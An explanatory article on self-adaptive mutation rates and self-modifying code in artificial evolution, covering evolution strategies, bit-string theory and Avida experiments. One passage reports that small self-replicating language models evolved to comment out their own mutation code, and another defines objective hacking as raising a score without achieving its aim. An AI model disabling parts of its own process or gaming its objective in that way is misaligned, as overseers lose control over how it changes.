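# Self-Adaptive Mutation and Self-Modifying Code in Artificial Evolution

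## What is the machinery of reproduction, and what does it mean for it to evolve?

Artificial evolution uses copying, random change and selection inside a computer, either to produce designs and programs or to study evolution itself. A program holds a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of them, scores the copies and uses the better ones as parents. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) traces the field to three groups that worked at nearly the same time in the 1960s. A group in San Diego developed evolutionary programming, another in Ann Arbor developed genetic algorithms, and students at the Technical University of Berlin founded evolution strategies. The Berlin students began with hardware, using their method in June 1964 to adjust a jointed plate in turbulent air. They changed all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, and kept the new setting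 unless it was worse.

In most artificial evolution systems, a person sets the rules for how offspring may differ from their parents. Those rules can also evolve. An individual then inherits a solution and some of the procedure for making further offspring, and selection can change both.

### The parts of the loop

An example is the toy problem OneMax, where each individual is a string of 100 bits and its score is the number of ones. A random string has about 50 ones, and the best possible string has 100.

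In each generation, the program picks a parent and copies its string. It then applies a variation operator, which turns one or more parents into a changed offspring. Here the operator is a mutation that flips each bit with probability 1/100, so one bit changes on average. Recombination, the other common operator, mixes the strings of two parents. A fitness function scores individuals and so influences which of them reproduce. In this example, it counts the ones in each string. After the program has made and scored a batch of offspring, a survival rule determines which strings stay in storage, and the program picks the next parents from those.

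Choosing parents and choosing survivors are separate decisions. In the evolution strategies that Beyer and Schwefel describe, the program draws parents at random, whatever their scores. Scores matter only in the survival rule, which keeps the best few individuals. That rule has two common versions. "Plus" selection lets parents compete with their offspring for a place, while "comma" selection discards every parent, even one that is better than all its offspring.

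*Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Eiben, Hinterding and Michalewicz, 1999) lists the components a designer has to supply: a representation, an evaluation function, variation operators with their probabilities, rules for selecting parents and for replacement, and a population of some size and layout. The list doesn't include copying, which in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm is a single operation in memory that never goes wrong, so nobody has to design it.

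The experimenter normally writes all of this. The outer loop is the code that chooses parents, runs the tests and stores the survivors. In nearly every system, it stays fixed for the whole run.

### Three ways to change a mutation rate

The mutation rate is the easiest part to let vary, and doing so is useful because the best rate changes as the search goes on. Doerr and Doerr (2018), in *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization*, illustrate this with LeadingOnes, a relative of OneMax in which the score is the number of correct bits before the first wrong one. For a string of n bits, the best fixed rate is about 1.59/n and needs around 0.77n² steps on average. A rate of 1/(score + 1), which falls as the score rises, needs around 0.68n², nearly 12% fewer.

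Eiben and colleagues distinguish parameter tuning, in which the experimenter finds a good value before the run and keeps it fixed, from parameter control, in which the value changes during the run. They divide control into three types by what determines the change.

Under a schedule, the value depends on elapsed time. Hinterding, Michalewicz and Eiben, in *Adaptation in Evolutionary Computation*, give an example that fits bit strings: a mutation probability of 0.5 − 0.3 × g/G, where g is the current generation and G the last one. The rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 whether or not the search is making progress. The 1999 paper calls this type "deterministic". Doerr and Doerr prefer "scheduled", because a schedule can include random draws and still not depend on progress.

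Under feedback control (the "adaptive" type), a rule outside the individuals adjusts the value according to how the search is going. The oldest example is the one-fifth rule from evolution strategies. If more than a fifth of recent mutations improved on their parents, the program enlarges the mutation step, and if fewer did, it shrinks it. *The (1+λ) Evolutionary Algorithm with Self-Adjusting Mutation Rate* (2017) applies a different rule to OneMax. The program makes half of the offspring at a rate below the current one and half at a rate above it. Then, with equal probability, it either adopts the rate that gave the best offspring or picks one of the two at random.

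In the remaining type, each individual carries its own value. A OneMax individual becomes a pair, the string and a rate. The rate is a strategy parameter, an inherited number that affects how offspring vary but not how the individual scores. Self-adaptation means letting such numbers mutate and pass to offspring along with the solution. Doerr, Witt and Yang (2018) use a simple version in *Runtime Analysis for Self-adaptive Mutation Rates*. To make an offspring, the program first multiplies or divides the parent's rate by a constant F, with equal probability. It then flips the bits at the new rate and stores that rate with the new string. It keeps the offspring with the best score, preferring the lower rate in a tie. The program doesn't measure which rate is better, so a rate persists only because the string stored with it was selected.

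On OneMax the inherited rate and the feedback rule need the same order of evaluations. Doerr and colleagues proved that, for large enough λ, their algorithm with an inherited rate and λ offspring per generation needs on the order of nλ/log λ + n log n evaluations, which is the best order possible for mutation-based algorithms of this kind. The feedback rule requires the designer to work out more beforehand. Doerr and colleagues argue that its mix of greedy and random choices would have been hard to find without first understanding the mathematics.

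In the self-adaptive algorithm, the experimenter no longer chooses the mutation rate but does choose how it mutates. This means picking F (32 in the proof, though Doerr and colleagues suspect a smaller value would work better in practice) and the upper and lower limits on the rate. The experimenter also still picks the number of offspring and the tie-break.

Making one part of the machinery heritable can also interfere with another. Suppose a string with 90 ones carries a mutation rate of 1/2. Flipping every bit with probability 1/2 produces a random string, and fewer than one random string in 10¹⁶ has 90 ones. If the survival rule keeps parents, this individual stays in the population with its harmful rate, because a new rate can enter only with an offspring good enough to replace it. Doerr and colleagues warn that this can make the running time exponential even on OneMax, so they discard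 the parents. The best string found so far can then disappear, so each generation needs enough offspring to make a near-copy of it likely.

### Second-order selection

How can selection adjust a parent's mutation rate if the rate has no effect on the parent's score? For example, two parents with 90 ones each both have a fitness of 90, even if one carries a mutation rate of 1/100 and the other 10/100.

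Their offspring are another matter. At rate p, a parent with 90 ones loses 90p of them on average and gains 10p from its ten zeros, so its offspring average 90 − 80p. That comes to 89.2 ones for the low rate and 82 for the high one. Doerr and colleagues give the exact probability that a parent with k wrong bits out of n has an offspring with exactly i fewer wrong bits:

$$P(i)=\sum_{u-v=i}B(u;k)\,B(v;n-k),\qquad B(m;N)=\binom{N}{m}p^{m}(1-p)^{N-m}$$

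B(m; N) is the chance that exactly m out of N bits flip, so each term covers the case in which u wrong bits become right while v right bits become wrong. With k = 10 and n = 100, adding up the terms gives these chances:

| Rate carried by the parent | Average ones in offspring | Offspring better than the parent | Offspring equal to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 89.2 | 4.0% | 40% |
| 10/100 | 82.0 | 0.07% | 0.2% |

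Suppose each parent leaves 100 offspring and the best 20 of the 200 survive. About 44 of the low-rate parent's offspring will have 90 ones or more, while the other parent will usually have none that do. Nearly every survivor will therefore carry the low rate, even though the fitness function doesn't use the rate.

The result reverses early in the run. If two parents have 50 ones each, their offspring average 50 at either rate, but the high rate spreads them more widely. About one in 15 offspring gains five or more ones at the high rate, compared with roughly one in 11,000 at the low rate, so high-rate offspring fill most of the 20 places.

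Biologists use the term indirect, or second-order, selection for selection on a trait through its effect on the quality of descendants rather than on the bearer's own score. Wagner (2022), in *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second‐order selection*, explains why it is weaker than ordinary selection, in that it works only under restrictive conditions. A mutation rate has consequences only when mutations happen, and in nature there is often less than one per genome per generation. Wagner's main example is the mutator, a bacterial gene variant that damages DNA repair and so raises the mutation rate. In a new environment, some of the extra mutations help. When one of them spreads through the population, the mutator spreads with it unless recombination separates the two. The advantage is usually short-lived because, once the population has adapted, most new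 mutations are harmful and indirect selection removes the mutator.

OneMax has the same turning point, somewhere between 50 and 90 ones. It also makes the process look easier than it usually is, because each generation contains hundreds of mutations and the quality of a rate shows immediately in the offspring. When a high rate would help only after many generations, its carriers may die out first.

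*Wanted*, a 2026 population-genetics paper, argues that a capacity to adapt can itself be an adaptation without any foresight, contrary to the old objection that evolution cannot prepare for the future. Indirect selection raises variability only while the benefit of useful variants outweighs the damage from harmful ones, and otherwise lowers it. An experiment by Barnett and colleagues (2025) supports the claim that selection can raise variability. As the review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* recounts, they forced bacteria to switch repeatedly between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a short, highly mutable DNA repeat that worked as a reversible switch in a regulatory gene. Because the bacteria had to keep changing, the capacity to change remained useful. The experiment is good evidence that this process can happen, but poor evidence of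 how often it does, because the result came from one lineage under a regime built to reward change.

Everything above depends on keeping the inherited number out of the score. A common way to handle constraints is to subtract a penalty, multiplied by a weight, for every violation. Suppose that OneMax strings must keep their last ten bits at zero, and that each string carries its own penalty weight. If mutation reduces a string's weight to zero, filling the last ten bits with ones raises its score. Eiben and colleagues say that this lets evolution "cheat". It is a small case of objective hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. An inherited mutation rate does not allow this, because a string's score does not depend on the rate it carries.

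### Programs that copy themselves

A self-adaptive bit string carries its own mutation rate, but code outside the string reads that rate, copies the string and flips its bits. A digital organism, by contrast, is a computer program that reproduces by running instructions in its own genome. The best-known examples run in Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s, and in Avida, which followed in 1993. The computer supplies memory and processor time, much as an environment supplies space and energy. Programs that make more working copies of themselves become more common, so such a system can run without a fitness function.

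In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) uses bus schedules to distinguish improvement by selection from self-replication. Engineers often use genetic algorithms to improve bus schedules through selection, but a schedule cannot replicate itself. Hintze also recalls the mathematician John von Neumann's account of self-reproduction, in which a machine needs a description of itself and uses it twice, once as instructions for building the offspring and once as material to copy into it.

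The copying code is now part of the genome rather than supplied by the designer, so a mutation can break or alter it. Score and strategy parameter are also no longer cleanly separate, because one change to the copying code can affect both how many offspring a program leaves and how much they vary. Hintze built small language models whose output was a program for copying and mutating the model's own weights. In 12 populations, nearly every working model came to add two characters to the mutating line, turning it into a comment, which the computer skips. From then on, the offspring were exact copies and evolution stopped.

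### From a rate to a whole program

The systems that hand over some of this machinery differ mainly in how much of it an individual inherits. In order of increasing scope, with OneMax as the measure:

| What is heritable | What a OneMax individual would carry besides its bits | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| A rate | The probability of flipping a bit | Evolution strategies, self-adaptive genetic algorithms |
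| An operator | A procedure that takes a parent string and returns a changed one | Evolved genetic operators |
| The copying code | The instructions that build its offspring | Tierra, Avida, autoconstruction |
| A learning rule | A rule for improving its bits during its own lifetime, and for revising that rule | Self-modifying learners |
| A whole program | All the code it runs, including the code that edits code | The Gödel machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine |

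In autoconstruction, each evolving program contains the code that builds its offspring, as a digital organism does, but the experimenter still sets a problem and scores the answers. The last two rows contain self-referential systems, which can read and change the part of themselves that makes the changes. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that edit their own code, replaces the proof with a test.

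The rows do not form a strict sequence. A learner may revise its own learning rule without producing offspring, and a digital organism may fully control its own copying while the surrounding system adds errors at a fixed rate.

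## How can a mutation rate evolve when each individual carries its own?

In an evolution strategy, an individual is usually a list of real numbers, such as the angles of a jointed plate, and mutation adds a random amount to each. The typical size of these amounts is the step size, σ, which plays the same role as the flip rate for bit strings. A fixed step size soon stops working. Beyer and Schwefel show a run with ten variables, each starting 10 units from its best value, with σ fixed at 1. Progress is fast at first and then almost stops, because nearly every step of that size overshoots close to the optimum.

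In a 1973 book, Ingo Rechenberg, one of the Berlin founders, proposed two remedies: the one-fifth rule, which works from outside the individuals, and self-adaptation of σ. Meyer-Nieberg (2007) recounts in *Self-Adaptation in Evolution Strategies* that Rechenberg compared the two on simple test functions, where the population with inherited step sizes converged faster. Self-adaptation also worked on problems unsuited to the one-fifth rule. In 1967, Reed, Toombs and Barricelli had already evolved simplified-poker players whose genomes included their own mutation and crossover probabilities. Hans-Paul Schwefel gave self-adaptation its standard form in 1974.

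### The log-normal rule

Suppose a parent has n variables x and a step size σ. The program makes an offspring in two steps:

$$\sigma'=\sigma\,e^{\tau N(0,1)},\qquad x'=x+\sigma' N(0,I)$$

N(0,1) is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, and N(0,I) is a set of n such draws, one per variable. An offspring that survives keeps both x' and σ'. The learning rate τ is a constant that determines how far a step size can move in one generation, and it is usually set near 1/√n. For 100 variables τ is 0.1, so about two-thirds of offspring get a step size within roughly 10% of their parent's.

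Multiplication keeps σ positive, which addition would not guarantee. It also suits a simple bowl-shaped problem, where the best step size is proportional to the distance from the optimum, so σ should shrink by a constant factor per generation as the search closes in. The exact distribution of the multiplier matters less on this problem. Rechenberg's variant tosses a coin to decide whether to multiply or divide σ by a constant, and a constant of 1 + τ does nearly as well as possible on the bowl. Doerr and colleagues use the same method for bit strings, with a factor F.

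A larger τ corrects a badly wrong σ sooner, but it also scatters the offspring's step sizes more widely around a good value. Meyer-Nieberg reports that the correction time scales as 1/τ², so with τ near 1/√n it grows in proportion to n.

The program must mutate σ before using it to move x, because selection acts only on the score of x'. If it moved x with the parent's σ and mutated σ afterward, the survivor would carry a step size that had not affected its score. With one parent per generation, σ would then drift at random.

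Discarding parents prevents a good solution with a harmful mutation rate from blocking the population. Beyer and Schwefel add another reason. Very short steps improve on the parent almost half the time, while steps of the best length do so only about a fifth of the time. If each parent has too few offspring, selection favors short steps because they succeed more often. Beyer and Schwefel therefore want at least about five offspring per parent, enough to expect one success. When parents are discarded and σ is too large, most offspring are worse than their parent, and selection keeps the least bad, which tend to have shorter steps. Colleagues in the 1970s found discarding parents absurd because it throws away good solutions.

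### A worked example

The standard test problem is the sphere, where the score depends only on the distance R to the optimum. If one parent produces ten offspring and the program keeps the best of them, how much closer to the optimum does one generation get?

Each mutation has one component that points toward the optimum and n − 1 that point sideways. The useful component has length σz, where z is a standard normal draw. The sideways ones together have a squared length of about nσ², and by Pythagoras they add about nσ²/(2R) to the distance. When n is large, this loss is almost the same for every offspring with the same σ, so the winner is the one with the largest z. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages c ≈ 1.54. The expected progress φ is therefore

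$$\varphi = c\,\sigma-\frac{n\sigma^{2}}{2R}$$

Multiplying by n/R, and writing φ\* for φn/R and σ\* for σn/R, gives the form in which Hans-Georg Beyer's theory states it:

$$\varphi^{*}=c\,\sigma^{*}-\frac{\sigma^{*2}}{2}$$

The formula is exact only as n goes to infinity, but it is a fair guide at n = 100. For 100 variables and a distance of 10, it gives these values:

| Step size σ | Expected progress in one generation |
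|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.02 |
| 0.077 | 0.089 |
| 0.154 | 0.118 |
| 0.231 | 0.089 |
| 0.308 | 0 |
| 0.462 | −0.36 |

The best step is 0.154. A step twice as long makes no progress, and anything longer moves the population away from the optimum. Steps that are too short always make some progress, however little.

A fixed step of 0.154 would halve the distance and then stall at distance 5, where it is twice the best value. If σ instead shrinks in proportion to the distance, each generation removes about 1.2% of the remaining distance, which halves roughly every 59 generations. σ therefore has to fall by only about 1.2% per generation, while mutation with τ = 0.1 spreads the offspring's step sizes by about 10%, which gives selection plenty of variation to work on.

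The same arithmetic shows roughly how selection finds the right step size. At distance 10, an offspring with step σ' and a useful draw z ends up about σ'z − 5σ'² closer to the optimum. For the z of a typical winner, 1.54, this gain is largest at σ' = 0.154. Among lucky offspring, those whose steps are slightly closer to 0.154 than their parent's therefore end up nearer the optimum than those whose steps are further from it.

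According to Meyer-Nieberg, real runs always make less progress than the theoretical maximum because the inherited σ fluctuates around its best value. Mathematical proofs came later than the method. In 2005 Anne Auger proved that, with one parent and enough offspring, the logarithm of the distance to the optimum changes at a constant average rate over a long run on the sphere function. The proof doesn't determine whether that rate is negative, which means convergence, or positive, so researchers have to find out by simulation.

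### A step size for each variable

One σ for everything is a poor fit when the problem is much more sensitive to some variables than to others. Schwefel extended the rule so that variable i has its own step size:

$$\sigma_i'=\sigma_i\,e^{\tau' N(0,1)+\tau N_i(0,1)},\qquad x_i'=x_i+\sigma_i' N_i(0,1)$$

The first random draw in the exponent is shared by all variables, so it lengthens or shortens every step together. The second is made separately for each variable. For n variables, the usual settings are τ' = 1/√(2n) for the shared draw and τ = 1/√(2√n) for the separate draws, which are about 0.07 and 0.22 when n is 100. Mutations then form an ellipsoid that is longer in some directions than in others, but its axes still line up with the variables.

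In a narrow valley that runs diagonally, good steps change two variables together. To produce such correlated mutations, individuals also carry angles that rotate the ellipsoid. Each angle mutates by adding a normal draw with a standard deviation of 0.0873 radians, or five degrees. A full set for n variables has n(n + 1)/2 strategy parameters, or 5,050 for 100 variables.

Selection acts on all of an offspring's mutation parameters through a single score. Beyer and Schwefel warn that small populations under strong selection tend to end up searching in only some of the dimensions. They also report that full correlation went largely unused for a long time, partly because computing power was limited and partly because people preferred very small populations.

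### Adjusting the step size centrally

The one-fifth rule does not use inheritance. Rechenberg calculated that, at the best step size, about 27% of mutations succeed on the sphere and 18% in a long straight corridor, and he chose 20% as a compromise. The program has one parent and one offspring at a time. It adjusts σ once every several generations, often every n, dividing it by a constant between 0.85 and 1 to lengthen the step or multiplying it by the same constant to shorten it.

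On a sphere without noise, the rule gains at best about 0.2 per evaluation in normalized units, compared with about 0.12 for the best of ten offspring in the example above, although ten processors could make those ten offspring at once. But the rule can control only one number, and it needs a problem where sufficiently small steps succeed more than a fifth of the time.

Later central methods also use the direction of successful steps. Cumulative step-size adaptation, which Ostermeier, Gawelczyk and Hansen developed in the 1990s, keeps a fading sum s of the steps that selection has accepted:

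$$s\leftarrow(1-a)\,s+\sqrt{a(2-a)\mu}\;\bar z,\qquad \sigma\leftarrow\sigma\exp\!\left[\frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{\lVert s\rVert}{\chi_n}-1\right)\right]$$

Here z̄ is the average mutation of the μ selected offspring, measured in units of σ, and χₙ (about √n) is the length s would have if selection were random. If successive steps point the same way, s is longer than χₙ and the program raises σ, since fewer, longer steps would have covered the same distance. If the steps cancel out, the program lowers σ. The designer sets the memory a and the damping D.

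CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) adds a similar update for the whole shape of the ellipsoid. It covers the same range of mutations as the 5,050 inherited numbers, but the population shares a single set, which a formula computes from the record of successful steps. Offspring carry no strategy parameters, so selection no longer acts on step sizes. CMA-ES has become the leading evolution strategy.

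One objection to inherited step sizes is that selection favors immediate gains, even when the step size that produces them is a poor choice in the longer run. Beyer and Schwefel describe a remedy that still uses evolution to choose the settings. In a nested strategy, several populations run in isolation for a number of generations with different settings, and an outer strategy then selects among the populations. This tests the settings over a longer period but requires running many searches instead of one.

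Comparisons between inherited and central control have had mixed results. Omeradzic and Beyer (2024), in *Mutation Strength Adaptation of the (μ/μ_I, λ)-ES for Large Population Sizes*, tested both on a 100-variable sphere with 100 parents and 200 offspring. Self-adaptation with τ = 1/√(2n) made normalized progress of about 3.5 per generation, against 2.3 and 0.7 for two standard settings of the cumulative method, which controls the step size centrally. Halving τ reduced self-adaptation's progress to 1.1. Its normalized step then settled at about the same size as that of the cumulative version that reached 2.3, so the scatter of step sizes among offspring accounts for much of the difference between those two results. Meyer-Nieberg notes that Arnold and MacLeod found self-adaptation performed worst of the methods they compared on noisy ridge-shaped problems.

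Theory has also advanced for strategies with a single, centrally adjusted step size. *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* (Gissler, 2026) proves that, on functions with many minima, if such a strategy starts close enough to a smooth, bowl-shaped minimum with a small enough σ, its distance to that minimum shrinks exponentially with high probability. Convergence cannot be certain because a normally distributed step can always leave the bowl. The theorem requires cautious settings and covers neither the cumulative sum nor CMA-ES, which has its own proof for ellipsoid-shaped problems. It also does not guarantee that the nearest minimum is the best one.

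### A bias in the log-normal rule

The log-normal rule is as likely to halve a step size σ as to double it. But halving subtracts σ/2 while doubling adds σ, so the mean new step size is larger than σ, at σ·exp(τ²/2). With n = 100 variables and the common setting τ = 1/√(2n), the mean increase is 0.25% per generation.

This hardly matters for a single line of descent, because the typical step size doesn't change. But many evolution strategies give the next generation the average of the survivors' step sizes, which includes the excess. Without selection, σ would double about every 280 generations. Designers generally regarded this upward drift as useful, since it lengthens the steps where the scores give no guidance.

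Omeradzic and Beyer, in *Bias in Standard Self-Adaptive Evolution Strategies* (2024), tested the log-normal rule on the Rastrigin function, a wide bowl covered with regular ripples, each with its own minimum. With 20 variables, 1,000 parents and 2,000 offspring, all 100 runs got stuck at a nearly constant distance from the optimum. The cumulative method solved the same problem easily.

When the ripples are fine compared with the steps, they affect the scores much as random noise would. Selection still favors shorter steps, but too weakly to overcome the upward drift, so σ stops falling. In the theory, the two effects balance at a normalized step of √μ, where μ is the number of parents. Both are proportional to τ², so reducing τ weakens them by the same factor and does not change where they balance.

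Drawing the new step size as σ(1 + τN(0,1)) removes the drift, because the average is exactly σ. A rare negative value is harmless because a normal mutation is symmetric. With this rule all 100 runs reached the global optimum, but with still finer ripples the runs converged to local minima. Drift can still be useful for carrying a population out of a poor region, and it helps on noisy problems, where longer steps make real differences in score easier to detect.

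### Inherited rates on bit strings

*Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations* (Dang and Lehre, 2016) gave the first rigorous analysis of how long self-adaptation takes for bit strings. In the algorithm it analyzes, every string carries one of two mutation rates. An offspring keeps its parent's rate with probability 1 − p and otherwise switches to the other. The algorithm then flips the offspring's bits at the resulting rate.

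The program chooses each parent by tournament, drawing two strings at random and taking the better one, so the best string has about two offspring per generation. If mutation flips χ bits on average, an offspring is an exact copy with probability about e^−χ. The best string therefore leaves about 2e^−χ exact copies on average. Once χ exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, that number is less than one, and the population loses good strings faster than it replaces them.

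Dang and Lehre built a problem on which this limit matters. They changed LeadingOnes so that the string of all zeros scores m, a fixed fraction of the string's length, and they started the whole population there. With χ below about 0.41, exact copies of the starting string fill more than half the population, and strings that differ from it die out before they collect m leading ones. With χ above 0.69, the population cannot keep the optimum. Choosing at random between a rate just under 0.41 and one slightly above 1.10 also fails, because the best string still averages just under one exact copy. In all three cases, the running time grows exponentially with the string's length.

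When strings inherit the same two rates and p = 1/20, the expected time is at most of the order of nλ log λ + n² evaluations, where λ is the population size. Some high-rate strings leave the starting point and begin to climb. Further up, mutation at the high rate flips leading ones too often, and descendants that have switched to the low rate replace the high-rate strings.

This is an exponential speed-up over either rate alone and over a random mixture, but the theorems do not cover fixed rates between 0.41 and 0.69, so a well-chosen single rate in that range might also work. Doerr and colleagues also call the example slightly artificial, particularly because every string must start at the same local optimum. Dang and Lehre's experiment on ordinary LeadingOnes is closer to normal use. In 1,000 runs with 200 bits, most strings carried the high rate until the better part of the population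 had about 60 leading ones, and nearly all had switched to the low rate by 108 leading ones.

Doerr and colleagues' proof for OneMax, described in the previous section, has the opposite strengths. The problem is standard, but the gain is small. The best known running time with a fixed rate contains a term of order nλ log log λ/log λ, and the inherited rate removes the factor log log λ, which is only about 2 for a thousand offspring. The achievement is that the inherited rate follows a complicated optimum without advance knowledge of it. The ideal number of flips is about n/2 when half the bits are wrong and drops to the order of log λ once clearly fewer than half are. Even at a fixed rate of 1/n, preserving the best string takes about 15 offspring per generation for 1,000 bits.

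Researchers still study feedback rules as an alternative for bit strings. The algorithm in *Anytime Analysis on BinVal* (2026) keeps a single rate outside the string and multiplies it by one of two constants, depending on whether the latest offspring was accepted.

### What the designer still fixes

As on OneMax, the designer controls selection. The designer also chooses the form of the distributions used to mutate the variables and the step size, and the Rastrigin runs show how much the step-size distribution can matter. For the variables, Yao and Liu replaced the normal distribution with the Cauchy distribution, which produces very long jumps far more often. Their version did better on problems with many local optima.

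The designer also sets τ. Meyer-Nieberg reports that strategies with one parent tolerate a wide range of values, while those that average their survivors make near-optimal progress only within a narrow range. Averaging the survivors' variables cancels much of the sideways error in their mutations, so the population could use longer steps. But selection chooses the step sizes before this averaging, based on offspring that still have the full error.

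Making τ heritable would require another rule to mutate τ. In 1992, Thomas Bäck avoided this for bit strings by writing the mutation rate into the genome as bits. The program reads the rate, mutates the rate's own bits at that rate, then reads the new rate and uses it to mutate the rest of the string. No separate learning rate is necessary, and on the problem of counting ones, the population came close to the best possible rates. However, a rate of zero never flips its own bits, so a lineage that reaches zero cannot leave it by mutation alone.

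## Why do inherited mutation rates so often end up too low?

Selection often pushes inherited mutation rates far below the level that would bring the most improvement, even when a low rate can rise again. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, measured the shortfall in Avida. They found the best fixed rate by trial, then let the rate evolve and compared the results.

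### Evolving rates in Avida

Each run began with 3,600 identical digital organisms in a new environment. Each had a genome of 100 instructions, which it copied one by one to reproduce. These first organisms could only copy themselves, but Avida rewarded any descendant that performed logic operations on strings of bits. Each rewarded operation doubled how fast the organism ran, and faster organisms left more offspring.

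In the first set of runs, Clune and colleagues kept the mutation rate fixed for about 15,000 generations. They tried 15 rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome, with 50 runs at each. Final fitness was highest at about 4.64 mutations per genome, but for the first 50 generations the lowest rate gave the highest fitness. A rate of 2.2 then led until about generation 230, when 4.64 overtook it.

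In the second set, each organism carried its own mutation rate, stored as a number outside its code. At each replication the rate had a 50% chance of changing, typically by about 7%, under a version of the log-normal rule. Organisms ran their own copying instructions, but Avida introduced errors at the rate set by the stored number. The experiment therefore tests self-adaptation as evolution strategies use it, not the evolution of copying code.

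| Mutation rate | Final fitness relative to the ancestor (log₁₀) |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.64 | 14.45 |
| Evolving, starting at 10 | 4.61 |
| Evolving, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 |

Each unit on this scale is a factor of ten, so the populations with evolving rates ended up roughly ten or more orders of magnitude less fit. When the mutation rate started at 10, it fell past the best rate and kept falling. When it started at 0.001, it rose for a while but stayed at less than a hundredth of the best rate.

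Clune and colleagues then tested whether the result held under other conditions. They used a different ancestor, changed the number of rewarded operations, and tried an alternating environment. They varied how often and how far the rates mutated, and in one version made increases up to 1.6 times as likely as decreases. In another version, a high rate also made the rate itself change more often. The evolved rates were too low in every case.

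Clune and colleagues showed why by mixing organisms that had the best fixed rate with otherwise identical organisms whose rate was zero. The zero-rate organisms could never improve, yet they drove the others extinct in all 50 runs, always in fewer than 40 generations. Organisms with rates of 1.0 and 2.154 also won all 50 of their contests against organisms with the best rate, though these took up to 800 generations.

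### The cost of harmful mutations

Population geneticists call the fitness that a population loses to harmful mutations its mutation load. Suppose that each offspring receives U new harmful mutations on average. If their number follows a Poisson distribution, a fraction e^−U of offspring receive none. When selection removes harmful mutations as fast as new ones arrive, the mutation-free individuals make up a constant share of the population. Only e^−U of their offspring remain mutation-free, so to hold that share they must reproduce e^U times as fast as the average. Mean fitness, relative to the best type, is therefore

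$$\bar w = e^{-U}$$

At U = 1 this is 0.37, and at U = 0.5 it is 0.61. A lineage that halves its harmful mutation rate from 1 to 0.5 will therefore eventually reproduce about 65% faster than its rivals, even though the change does not improve how the organisms work.

*Does Mutation Rate Depend on Itself?* points out that the load does not depend on how harmful the mutations are. A mildly harmful mutation reduces each carrier's fitness less but stays in the population longer. The formula assumes an infinitely large population, a constant U, and mutations that don't change each other's effects. It also counts only harmful mutations, so it does not imply a mean fitness of e^−4.64 at Avida's best rate. Some mutations in Avida have no effect, and populations can evolve genomes that tolerate mutation better.

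The benefit of a lower mutation rate is also delayed. A lineage that lowers its rate keeps the harmful mutations it already has, and gains an advantage only as its rivals accumulate more. *Consequences of mutator hitchhiking in asexual populations*, a lecture on bacterial experiments, notes that this advantage can take many generations to appear when each mutation does little damage.

The lecture also shows that if every individual would leave two offspring without mutation, the load becomes fatal when U exceeds 0.69, because 2e^−U then falls below one and the population shrinks. Dang and Lehre's bit strings have the same limit for the same reason.

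### The reduction principle

The contests in Avida are one case of a general result about modifier genes. A modifier gene has no effect on survival or reproduction and changes only how other genes pass to offspring, for example by altering their mutation rate. It is the biological counterpart of a strategy parameter.

The reduction principle holds that, in a population near equilibrium between selection and a process that produces variation, selection favors modifiers that reduce the rate of that process. *An Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Mutation Rates at Multiple Loci* (Altenberg, 2009) traces the principle to a 1972 paper by Marcus Feldman on recombination. Feldman, Uri Liberman, Lee Altenberg and others extended it to mutation and migration.

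Suppose a population has a fit type and an unfit type, and mutation turns a fraction μ of the fit type's offspring into the unfit type. As long as selection is strong enough to keep the fit type in the population, a lineage's long-run growth is proportional to 1 − μ, the share of the fit type's offspring that are also fit. A rare modifier that lowers μ makes its lineage grow faster than the others, so the modifier spreads. The same argument applies to each further reduction until μ reaches zero.

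Altenberg, Liberman and Feldman (2017), in *Unified reduction principle for the evolution of mutation, migration, and recombination*, proved the principle for models with any number of variants of each gene. Altenberg and colleagues also allowed the modifier to lie anywhere in the genome relative to the genes under selection. The conditions are still demanding:

- The population is very large and mates at random.
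- Selection is constant. *Evolution in changing environments* (2014) examines how the stable rates depend on the length and randomness of environmental changes.
- The population is already near equilibrium, so no beneficial mutation is in the middle of spreading.
- The modifier scales all the mutation probabilities it affects by the same factor. If it can set a separate rate for each gene, Altenberg shows that some rates may rise, provided that others fall enough to compensate.
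- The modifier controls the whole process. If it controls recombination while mutation continues independently, for example, selection can favor more recombination.

Finite population size also limits how far selection can lower the mutation rate, which is one reason organisms in nature still mutate. Lynch (2016) argues that selection can't favor a further reduction once the benefit is smaller than the random fluctuations in gene frequencies, which are on the order of one divided by the effective population size. In an asexual population with an effective size of 10,000, selection would stop favoring a mutation that halves the rate once U is below about 0.0002.

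An evolutionary algorithm violates the equilibrium condition while it is improving quickly, but nearly satisfies it when the population gathers around a local optimum and improvements become rare. Selection therefore pushes the mutation rate down most strongly when the population most needs large mutations to escape the optimum.

### Fitness valleys

Clune and colleagues suspected that local optima of this kind explained their results. Nobody can remove such optima from ordinary Avida, so they built a simpler version in which organisms did not copy themselves. Genomes had ten positions, each holding instruction A or B, and fitness depended only on how many copies of a key instruction a genome contained. That instruction helped in one season and harmed in the other, and the seasons changed every 300 generations, so there was always something to adapt to. They created a fitness valley by giving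 the minimum fitness to genomes with intermediate numbers of the key instruction.

When there was no valley or only a narrow one, mutation rates evolved to near the best fixed rate, whether they started at 0.00001 or 1. These populations did slightly better than those at the best fixed rate, presumably because they could adjust their rates during the run. As the valley widened, the best fixed rate rose because crossing required more mutations at once, but the evolved rate fell and ended up orders of magnitude too low.

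Another set of contests tested whether the wait for a beneficial mutation was responsible. With a valley three steps wide, the best rate was 0.24 mutations per genome. Clune and colleagues competed this rate against a rate of 0.06, starting all the organisms on the lower peak. The lower rate took over in 24 of 250 runs. When they removed the wait by placing one organism with the best rate on the far side of the valley, the lower rate took over in none of the runs.

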